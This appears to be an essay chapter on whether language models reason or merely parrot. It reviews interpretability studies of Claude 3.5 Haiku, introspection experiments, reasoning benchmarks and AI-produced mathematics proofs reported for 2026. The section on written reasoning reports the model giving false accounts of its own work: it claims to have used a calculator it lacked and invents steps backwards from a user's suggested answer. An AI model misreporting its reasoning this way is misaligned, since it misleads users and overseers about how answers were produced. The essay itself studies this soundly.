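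For a single prompt, the researchers then draw an attribution graph, which shows how much each feature contributed to the others and to the answer. A feature's contribution to another is its activity multiplied by the strength of the connection between them. If "Texas" has an activity of 4 and a connection of strength 0.5 to a feature for saying "Austin", it contributes 2. Another feature might contribute −1. These contributions add up to the total input of the "Austin" feature, so the researchers can follow the largest ones back toward the prompt. A full graph can have millions of connections. Ameisen and colleagues typically remove nine-tenths of the features, which reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%, and group the rest by hand.

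The graph describes the second network, which might reach the same answer in a different way. In a test on a smaller model that excluded the easiest prompts, the second network running on its own chose the same next token as the original only 50% of the time. The researchers add corrections to make the outputs match on the prompt they are studying, but they can't interpret the corrections. They therefore treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by intervening on the original model. These tests are fairly coarse, because the researchers usually alter a whole group of features at once and choose the layers where this has the largest effect.

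### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have first identified the state as Texas, as a person might, or it could have memorized the ending of a similar sentence.

The graph shows both routes. Features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", while the word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital. Together these activate features for saying "Austin". "Dallas" also has a connection to "Austin" that does not pass through "Texas".

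To check the longer route, the researchers suppressed each group of features in Claude itself. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but barely affected the features for naming a capital, and the model answered with other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that were not capitals. The researchers also ran the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find the features for California. On the Dallas prompt, they then suppressed "Texas" and activated "California", and the model answered "Sacramento".

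The swap alone would be weak evidence, because activating "California" strongly enough might produce "Sacramento" even in a model that normally ignores the state. The suppression tests make this less likely, since they show that "Dallas" normally activates "Texas" on the way to the answer. A defender of the parrot view can still say, it seems rightly, that the model has only joined two stored associations. But it joins them through a representation of Texas, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, and this is hard to describe as stitching together sequences of words.

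### A rhyme chosen before the line

The researchers gave the model a line of poetry, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". In the graph, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to improvise, choosing a rhyme only at the end of the line.

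These features also influenced the words in between. When the model wrote "like", the "rabbit" features activated features for making comparisons, which lead naturally to "like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". Altering the features had this effect only at the line break, which suggests that the model selects the line's last word there.

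In a random sample of 25 poems, Lindsey and colleagues activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its next line with that word 70% of the time. In one poem, the first line was about the moon's gentle light, and the model had originally followed it with a line about a peaceful night. With "green" activated, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which makes sense but no longer rhymes. Another line was "who tried to be helpful and green", so the model doesn't always write a line that suits the word.

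A model that outputs one token at a time can therefore prepare for a token several words ahead, but it is less clear how often it does so. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their second network had no features for some of the words.

### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "36+59=" correctly without writing out any steps. The graph shows two main parallel paths. One estimates the sum, combining "near 36" and "near 60" into "the sum is near 92". The other finds only the last digit, but exactly, combining "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" into "the sum ends in 5". The model then combines the two results to get 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. This works as long as the estimate is off by less than five, because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart.

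The last-digit path uses features that work like entries in an addition table, such as one for 6 and 9. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs this intermediate step. A single feature's input is the sum of separate contributions from the two numbers, *u*(*a*) + *v*(*b*). Suppose a feature were active for every sum equal to 5, including 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Its inputs for these two sums have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both pairs contain the same four contributions. If the first two inputs are above the feature's threshold, at least one of the others must be too, so the feature would also be active for a sum of 4 or 6. The model can avoid this by first detecting particular pairs of digits and then combining the pairs that have the same result.

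Interventions mostly confirmed the two paths. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, which is about the right size but has the wrong last digit. The 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, but suppressing the 9 gave 91 rather than the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, so the errors don't follow a simple rule.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 also appears in text that doesn't mention addition. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active just before the end time of a period that started at minute 6. Earlier periods had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and this one ended at minute 45. The feature was also active in a reference to volume 36 of a journal whose numbering counts from 1959, which puts that volume in 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. The model is using the same piece of arithmetic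 for different purposes, which a stored answer to "36+59=" couldn't explain.

When the researchers then asked the model how it had got 95, its answer was that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph showed no sign of this method, which is the one schools teach. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add through one process and to explain addition through another, by imitating explanations in its training text. The explanation is a good example of what critics mean by parroting, although the model's actual calculation is not.

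Longer written reasoning can be just as misleading. The model can't calculate the cosine of 23,423 directly, and in one case it claimed to have found it with a calculator it didn't have. When a user suggested an answer, the graph showed the model working backwards from it to invent an intermediate result that would lead there. But when the model wrote out steps for the square root of 0.64, the graph showed that it really was using the square root of 64.

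### How often the method works

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published cases from these successes and call the published cases a biased sample. They say that even in the successful cases they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

The model wasn't necessarily parroting on the other three-quarters of prompts, because the method has known blind spots. One is that it doesn't explain why the attention layers draw on some parts of the text rather than others. For example, when asked to choose the year the Second World War ended, Claude correctly picked option B, 1945. The graph shows that information about option B led to the answer "B", but not how the model recognised 1945 as correct. On unusual prompts, the uninterpretable corrections can make up almost the whole graph.

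A few well-tested counterexamples are enough to refute the strong parrot hypothesis, however the researchers selected them. But the same examples can't show that Claude usually answers in these ways, and they come from one model that is now two years old. The method has spread beyond its inventors. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made it available for models whose parameters are public, and Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath have presented replications and extensions by five organisations, including Google DeepMind.

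### Rules of thumb and exact algorithms

In 2024 Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues reported that several language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". They traced most of the models' accuracy to a small set of neurons that each respond to a simple pattern. One neuron might be active when the result falls in a certain range, and another when one of the numbers is even. Each neuron makes some answers more likely without calculating the answer itself, and together they usually make the correct one the most likely. Ameisen and colleagues found much the same in Claude, where almost no feature represented the full answer until the last few layers.

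Small networks can do better than this. In 2023 Neel Nanda, who also worked on Othello-GPT, and four co-authors took apart a one-layer network that had learned addition modulo 113. This works like adding hours on a clock with 113 of them, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network had seen only 30% of the possible sums. It turns each number *a* into an angle, *wa*, where *w* is a whole multiple of 2π/113, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. It can then add two angles with a formula from trigonometry:

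cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*))

For every possible answer *c*, the network calculates cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct answer. It does this for several values of *w* and adds the results, so the correct answer scores clearly higher than its neighbours.

Networks of this kind first memorise the sums they have seen and do badly on all others. Much later in training, they suddenly begin to get the others right. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025), a researcher discovered this effect, known as grokking, after going on holiday without stopping a training run. The network usually becomes simpler during grokking because it replaces many stored answers with one procedure. Next-token prediction can lead a network from memorising to a general method,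 though this network trained on a single task for far longer than it needed to memorise the examples.

The two kinds of arithmetic are more alike than they first appear. In 2025 Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark found that general language models also represent numbers partly by their position on circles, with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 100, and that much of their addition fits the clock method. Ameisen and colleagues consider their results a version of this method with high-precision and low-precision parts. The schoolbook method also relies on a memorised table for single digits, but it has a rule for carrying that makes it work for numbers of any length. An approximate path has no such rule, so the traced method should become unreliable as the numbers get longer, unless the model writes out the steps. "Shallow" is a fair description of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds in a single step, if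 it means that the method has a limited range.

### Tests of introspection

Although the model's account of carrying the 1 was false, Lindsey and colleagues found a simple case in which a model's statements about itself do depend on what is happening inside it. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for "can't answer" are active by default, and features for familiar people suppress them. Asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers basketball, but asked about the invented name Michael Batkin, it replies that it doesn't know. When the researchers activated the familiarity features, it named a sport for Batkin. The model can also make such errors without intervention. It recognised the name of the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and credited him with a famous paper he didn't write. The mechanism seems to track whether a name is familiar, which is only a rough guide to whether the model can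 answer correctly.

Jack Lindsey, who led that study, tested more demanding self-reports in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (October 2025). He recorded the internal activity associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added it to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation. He told the model he might do this and asked whether it noticed anything. In one successful trial, it reported a thought related to loudness or shouting before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept.

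Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the test, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time when Lindsey injected it at a strength and location chosen to work well. It almost never reported a concept when he had added none, so the successes were not lucky guesses. In another experiment, he inserted an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually called the word an accident, but it was more likely to accept the word as its own if he had also added the representation of "bread" to its earlier activity.

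These results show that a model's self-reports *can* depend on its internal state, which would not happen if the model only imitated human explanations. But a success rate of one in five under favourable conditions gives little reason to trust any particular report, and the test disturbs the model in a way that never happens in ordinary use. Tracing a model's internal computation still gives better evidence of how it reached an answer than asking the model does.

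### Degrees of understanding

The philosophers Beckmann and Queloz propose a way to connect such findings to the question of understanding. They start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected, and they distinguish three kinds of understanding, each with its own type of mechanism.

| Kind of understanding | What the model connects | A finding that fits |
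|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different descriptions of one thing, through a single representation | A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge |
| State of the world | Separate things, as facts that may change | Othello-GPT's board |
| Principled | Many facts, through a rule that produces them | The network that adds angles |

The Golden Gate Bridge feature comes from a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet by Adly Templeton and others at Anthropic. It was active for photographs of the bridge and for descriptions in several languages, most strongly when the bridge was the subject. A feature might only correlate with the bridge, so Beckmann and Queloz also require that the model use it to produce its output. When Templeton's team set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, it replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge".

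Lindsey and colleagues' work on translation provides further evidence for the conceptual kind. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features they had identified as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts. When they replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in the right language each time. English still acts as something of a default, but the core of the calculation doesn't depend on the language of the prompt. This counts against the view that the model handles only form, if "form" means particular strings of characters.

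Beckmann and Queloz emphasise that sophisticated mechanisms exist alongside crude ones in language models, as the two routes from Dallas to Austin do, and that a model may use whichever reduces its prediction error most efficiently. They therefore ask which mechanisms a model uses for a given task instead of placing all language models at one level, and they don't conclude that the models understand as people do. This approach fits the evidence better than a single verdict, but it oddly implies that a tiny network that can only add around a clock has the highest kind of understanding of its subject, while Claude probably has a lower kind for ordinary sums.

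One objection is that a mechanism shows how a system produces an answer, but not whether it understands. A pocket calculator has an exact circuit for addition, and Searle's man in the Chinese room had a complete rulebook, but neither mechanism establishes understanding. Beckmann and Queloz can reply that the type of mechanism matters, because a system that joins facts about places makes the kind of connections their definition requires, while a list of stored replies does not. This reply works for anyone who accepts the definition, but someone who thinks understanding also requires consciousness or contact with the world can accept every finding and still reject the conclusion. The findings are more decisive about the narrower parrot claims, because the claim that models recombine word sequences is about how they work.

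### Are neurons readable after all?

In late 2026 several researchers challenged the idea that had made a second network necessary, which was that single neurons mix several functions. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) had repeated this standard view as recently as August in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. In October Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the classic evidence for it. The best-known example was a neuron in an image network that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata blames such mixtures mainly on flaws in that network's design and on weak tools for studying it. With a better design but the same size and training data, at least 99% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret.

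Cammarata, who calls the essay a working hypothesis, also estimates that about 90% of neurons in a language model have one main job, if positive and negative activity are counted separately. Goodfire's paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), tested a Qwen model that sends each token through a few specialised parts. Keeping only the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons in those parts raised the model's prediction error by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), applied the same limit on added error to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest, so a single answer may be harder to follow in a larger model even if each neuron is clear.

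Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), published by Anthropic, points in a similar direction. They studied both what activates a model's neurons and what those neurons add to its output. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these generally represented concepts related to the fact.

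In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits in a model's own neurons, using the same kind of question about cities and state capitals. They found small sets of neurons for particular steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and could change the answer by altering them. For the parrot dispute, this work is mainly useful as a check on circuit tracing, because the "Texas" step could have been partly a product of the second network. The two-step route therefore doesn't depend on Anthropic's choice of method.

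Readable neurons are not in themselves evidence of understanding, since ELIZA's rules were readable too. One of Shone and Dunlap's examples fits the parrot view. A neuron in a Llama model promotes the word "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. The neuron's function is clear, but the two cases have only a string of letters in common.

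No one yet has a complete account of a large model. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully decomposing models toward more immediate safety work. One reason is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, so more of its work can be found only with interpretability methods.

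## Whether models reason: benchmarks and mathematics

The circuits that researchers have traced inside language models carry out short chains of reasoning. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, takes two steps to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, first identifying Texas and then Austin. People who say that language models cannot reason usually mean longer chains, and the evidence about those comes mostly from testing which problems models can solve.

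In this dispute, reasoning means reaching correct conclusions on problems unlike those already seen, through steps that help produce the answer. It differs from recall, which needs only a memory of the problem or a near copy of it. It also differs from trying answers until one passes a check, as when someone opens a four-digit padlock by trying up to 10,000 combinations. The lock shows which combination is right, so the person doesn't have to work it out. The condition about steps excludes explanations that play no part in producing the answer, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carried the 1. The definition doesn't require consciousness or an intention to communicate.

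### One word problem and four changes to it

A right answer alone doesn't distinguish reasoning from recall, so many researchers change problems that a model can solve. Suppose Maya picks 30 apples on Monday and twice as many on Tuesday, then gives 25 to a neighbour. She has 30 + 60 − 25 = 65 left.

| Change to the problem | Right answer | Revealing wrong answer | What that answer suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
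| New numbers: she picks 34 on Monday and gives away 27 | 75 | 65 | The model memorised the original |
| "Half as many" replaces "twice as many" | 20 | 65 | The model follows the familiar problem instead of the one in front of it |
| Added: "Eight of Tuesday's apples are small" | 65 | 57 | The model has learned that word problems use every number they mention |
| Twenty more days of picking and giving | Depends on the numbers | A near miss | The model knows the method but makes slips |

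A model's score can fall steeply as problems get longer even if it handles the last step as well as the first. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time will get 20 steps in a row right only about 67% of the time, since 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67. People also make mistakes, and some would subtract the small apples, so a test of this kind needs human results for comparison.

### Changed rules and unlikely answers

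In 2023 Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 and other language models on eleven familiar tasks with changed rules. In base 10, for example, 27 + 62 is 89, but in base 9 it is 100, because a column carries when it reaches nine. The procedure is otherwise the same, so a model that has learned addition in general should be able to add in both bases. The researchers also asked simple questions to check that the models had understood the changed rules. The models usually did better than chance under the new rules but much worse than under the usual ones. This is evidence that they have a partly general skill and do not only recite, though the skill depends heavily on practice.

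Tom McCoy, who had earlier measured how much models copy, and four colleagues found a related weakness that year in *Embers of Autoregression*. They argued that a system trained to predict text will do better when the right answer is likely text, even if likelihood has nothing to do with the task. One test used a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet. Decoding takes the same steps for every message, but GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of messages that were likely sequences of words and only 13% of unlikely ones.

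McCoy's team repeated the test in 2024 on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and got 92% and 47%. Training on long written solutions had improved both scores a great deal but left a gap between them. Those models are at least two years old, and it is unclear how much of the gap remains in the strongest models of late 2026. Writing out the steps ought to help most with tasks like base-9 addition, where each step is easy and the hard part is resisting a habit.

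### Irrelevant kiwis

GSM8K is a collection of about 8,500 school-level word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple created GSM-Symbolic by turning 100 of these problems into templates and generating 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most models scored somewhat lower on the new versions than on the originals, and their scores varied from one set of versions to the next.

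The variation is weaker evidence than it looks, since a model that answers 90% of such problems correctly can score anywhere from about 84% to 96% on a set of 100 by chance. A more informative test added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. On problems of this type, the worst-affected model's accuracy fell by more than 65 percentage points, and o1-preview's fell by about 17.5.

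Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were not reasoning formally but imitating solution steps from their training data. This explains the weaker models' errors well, because subtracting the small kiwis makes no sense to anyone who considers what the question is about. It is less convincing for o1-preview, which ignored the irrelevant clause most of the time. School problems rarely include useless numbers, so a reader familiar with them has some reason to try to use every number given. The results don't show how often such clauses mislead the newest models, but a model that was regularly misled by them could hardly complete a long proof, where most known facts are irrelevant to any given step.

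### The Tower of Hanoi

*The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper by Parshin Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, caused a larger argument. The researchers gave reasoning models four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise gradually. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones at medium difficulty, but past a certain puzzle size both failed almost completely. As puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less before answering. Giving them the solution procedure in the prompt hardly helped.

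The best-known reply came within days from Alex Lawsen, who listed Claude as his co-author and later described the piece as a joke that had got out of hand. It nevertheless made two serious points. First, the Apple researchers had marked models wrong for failing to solve river-crossing puzzles that have no solution. When the boat holds three, the puzzle is impossible for six or more pairs of people. Second, some solutions were too long for the models to write out. A tower of *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 discs take 32,767. At ten tokens a move, that is over 300,000 tokens, several times the models' output limit.

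Output limits can't explain all the failures. A Tower of Hanoi with ten discs takes 1,023 moves, or roughly 10,000 tokens, which would have fitted easily, but the models were already failing at that size. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the experiments in July 2025. Once they removed the river crossings that were impossible to solve, models solved versions with more than 100 pairs, but they still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs.

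The most likely explanation for the remaining failures is that occasional mistakes add up. A model that makes one mistake in a thousand moves will complete 1,023 moves correctly only about 36% of the time. Elliot Meyerson and colleagues tested this idea in November 2025 by having several fresh copies of a small language model vote on each move. Together the copies solved a tower of 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. The researchers had supplied the strategy, so the experiment didn't test whether the model could work out how to solve the puzzle. It does show that a model that fails on long puzzles may still understand each move.

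### Potemkin understanding

Marina Mancoridis, Keyon Vafa and colleagues asked in 2025 whether models can use the concepts they define. Examiners often accept a good definition as a sign of understanding because a person who gives one can usually apply it, but models may not fail in the same ways as people. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained a rhyme scheme in which alternate lines rhyme, but filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. It then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme. The researchers called this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

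The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. The researchers then measured how often the models failed to use the concepts they had defined correctly, on a scale where 0 means no failures and 1 means as many failures as guessing would produce. The rate was 0.55 for recognising examples and 0.40 each for writing and editing them. Recognising an example is a yes-or-no question, so a rate of 0.55 means about 72% of the answers were right.

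This is the evidence for shallow processing that is hardest to dismiss as a slip in a long calculation, because each task takes only a step or two. It supports the limited claim that models that can define a concept can fail to use it more often than people who can define it. Only one of the seven models, DeepSeek-R1, was a reasoning model. The others answered without first checking their work, and the rhyme example suggests that GPT-4o would have caught its own mistake if it had checked.

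### The ARC-AGI puzzles

In 2019 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, designed a test meant to make memorising useless. Each puzzle in his Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. One rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow. Each puzzle has its own rule, and Chollet kept some puzzles secret.

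Language models did very badly on ARC-AGI at first, and the test became one of the main pieces of evidence for people who thought that models only recall. In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computing. OpenAI had trained it partly on the public puzzles, but the secret ones had different rules. Chollet's organisation, the ARC Prize Foundation, released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025, and ARC-AGI-3, which consists of small video games, a year later. The games come with no stated rules or goal, so the player has to discover both by acting (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

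| Date | Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | o3 preview | 75.7% |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | Winner of the annual competition | 24.03% |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Winner of the annual competition | 91.25% |
| August 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | Claude Opus 5, alone and inside NVIDIA's agent system | 30%, 100% |
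| By October 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, in two setups | 62.7%, 99.9% |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6.2 Astra, in the more favourable setup | 100% |

The competition entries are systems built for the contest, so they are weaker evidence about general-purpose models than the other rows. The ARC-AGI-3 rows are hard to interpret for a different reason, which is that one model can get two very different scores. A program called a harness passes the game to the model, passes the model's moves back and controls what the model remembers between moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% for the standard harness, which lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. A news report by EconoTimes (2026) attributes the higher figure to a "provider adapter".

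OpenAI had shown earlier how much memory matters. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's puzzlement that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly on simple games. OpenAI changed one setting to keep the model's earlier reasoning available and another, compaction, to condense a long session so that it could continue. GPT-5.6 Sol then finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got beyond the first with the official harness.

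Neither setting gives the model any information about the games. The original low scores therefore partly measured forgetting, just as a chess player would do badly if they forgot the game after every move. An elaborate agent system, however, may supply some of the planning. NVIDIA (2026) credits the rise from 30% to 100% to the design of the whole system, and a defender of the parrot view can fairly attribute such a score to the system rather than to the language model alone.

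### From the olympiad to open problems

The strongest evidence that models reason comes from mathematics, where a correct proof has to consist of steps that support the conclusion. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main contest for secondary-school students, by solving five of the six problems. The problems were new, and both models wrote their proofs in ordinary language within the contest's time limit. Google DeepMind's silver-medal system of the previous year had relied on Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, but neither gold-medal model used it.

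Fourteen months later, in September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to an unsolved problem, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that OpenAI fully formalized its results in Lean, and that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had reported progress on the same problem hours earlier.

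On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. OpenAI estimates in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive public service. Most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026).

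Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) analyze the release in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and it made progress on 372, or roughly 9%. It claimed full solutions to 63% of those and solutions to special cases of another 27%. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples, which a program can sometimes find by trying many cases. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the manuscripts, and 14 others needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues call normal for research at this level. They add that AI systems had struggled with school word problems only five years earlier.

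One of the results went far beyond known work. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros lie in a vertical strip between 0 and 1, and the hypothesis places them all on the centre line, at ½. Until October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a sliver along each edge that narrows with height. OpenAI's model proved that there are none to the right of ⅞ and, by symmetry, none to the left of ⅛.

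Mathematicians have a formula that estimates how many primes there are below *x*. Ignoring slowly growing factors, the new theorem limits the formula's error to about *x*^(7/8), and the full hypothesis would limit it to about *x*^(1/2). For *x* = 10¹⁶, these limits are 10¹⁴ and 10⁸, so the limit under the full hypothesis is a million times smaller.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude over several months. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean and also covers a more general hypothesis. On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI separately proved another famous conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, which states that no small circuit of additions and multiplications can compute a quantity called the permanent of a grid of numbers. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) compares the minimum circuit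 sizes that the two proofs give for an *n*-by-*n* grid. Anthropic's grows like exp((log *n*)^(4/3)) and OpenAI's like exp((log *n*)^(5/4)). Either is enough to prove the conjecture, because a small circuit has size at most *n*ᵏ for some fixed *k*, and *n*ᵏ = exp(*k* log *n*) is smaller than both bounds once *n* is large.

### How far a computer check can be trusted

Lean checks whether each step of a proof follows from definitions, assumptions and earlier results. It doesn't check whether the theorem is the one that mathematicians care about. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard on the Xena blog, gives a deliberately faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

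About 45% of the manuscripts in the October release came with some Lean code, and Xena counts 290 theorems that have it. For about 38 of those, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though it sometimes proves an intermediate result. The code for the other roughly 250 does state the main result. Buzzard wrote in November that people had not yet run all the necessary tests on many of these, though he had no reason to expect failures. The three withdrawn manuscripts had no Lean code.

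The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has been checked much more thoroughly. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies it on four grounds. Experts had already vetted the statement, which belongs to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement. Several proof checkers accepted the exported proof, including two that have themselves been proved never to accept a false proof. The hypothesis is therefore proved, though hardly anyone can yet explain why it is true.

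### Contamination

A serious objection to early benchmark scores was that the test questions, or near copies of them, might be in a model's training data. GSM8K and its answers, for example, had been on the web for years. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote a thousand new problems in the style of GSM8K to measure the effect. Several models did noticeably worse on the new problems, though the strongest models of the time scored only slightly lower.

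A model can't have memorised a proof that nobody had written, so contamination in the ordinary sense can't explain the solutions to open problems. A weaker objection is that the decisive idea may already have been in the literature, which is plausible in some cases. Buckmaster and Alpöge's work on Navier–Stokes built on a programme that two other mathematicians had begun. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a number theorist's view that Alpöge's proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. But mathematicians also work from earlier ideas, and much of what people mean by reasoning in mathematics is seeing which of thousands of known results will fit together.

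Some of the constructions look unfamiliar even to specialists. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had tried for years to prove the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the difficulty of finding approximate answers. The October release included OpenAI's proof of it. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), by her husband, quotes messages in which she wrote that the proof introduces "a completely new bizarre code" that resembles neither of the standard ones. An expert's first impression can be wrong, but hers is hard to reconcile with the view that the model only fills in known patterns.

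### Help from checkers and people

Gary Marcus makes the best case for giving AI only part of the credit. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (2026), he calls the result amazing but argues that AI could not have produced it alone. The work took months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician, as well as Lean and Mathlib, a library of over two million lines that people had written over several years. He compares the result to Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997 with specialised methods that didn't carry over to much else.

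His point about guidance holds for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. His point applies much less to the October release, where most results each came from a single prompt. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, and says that the theorem about the zeta function did not come from its usual procedure.

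How much a checker helps depends on how good the guesses are. If a model has a 1% chance of writing a correct proof on each try, then after 300 tries it has about a 95% chance of having written at least one, and the checker will find it. But a program that chose each token of a 1,000-token proof at random from ten options, with only one correct sequence, would need around 10¹⁰⁰⁰ tries. A checker can turn occasional success into reliable success, but in these systems the language model is what makes success likely enough to happen at all. The padlock comparison fails for the same reason. The olympiad proofs also show that a model can write correct proofs without a formal checker while it works.

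Marcus has a stronger argument about training. Reasoning models learn from answers that a computer can check, and such answers are scarce in medicine and business. He notes that he predicted in 2024 that verifiable methods would help mathematics more than other fields. The mathematics results are consistent with his argument. They refute the claim that language models can't reason, but they don't show how well the same models reason about questions whose answers nobody can check quickly.

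### Uneven ability

The model behind the Unique Games proof could find the argument but not explain it properly. Moshkovitz found the paper so badly written that she needed another AI model to read it. She also found that its citations were often irrelevant. A mathematician able to prove the theorem probably wouldn't write it up that way. Together with the potemkin results, this suggests that we should not infer one ability in a model from another, even where we could safely do so for a person.

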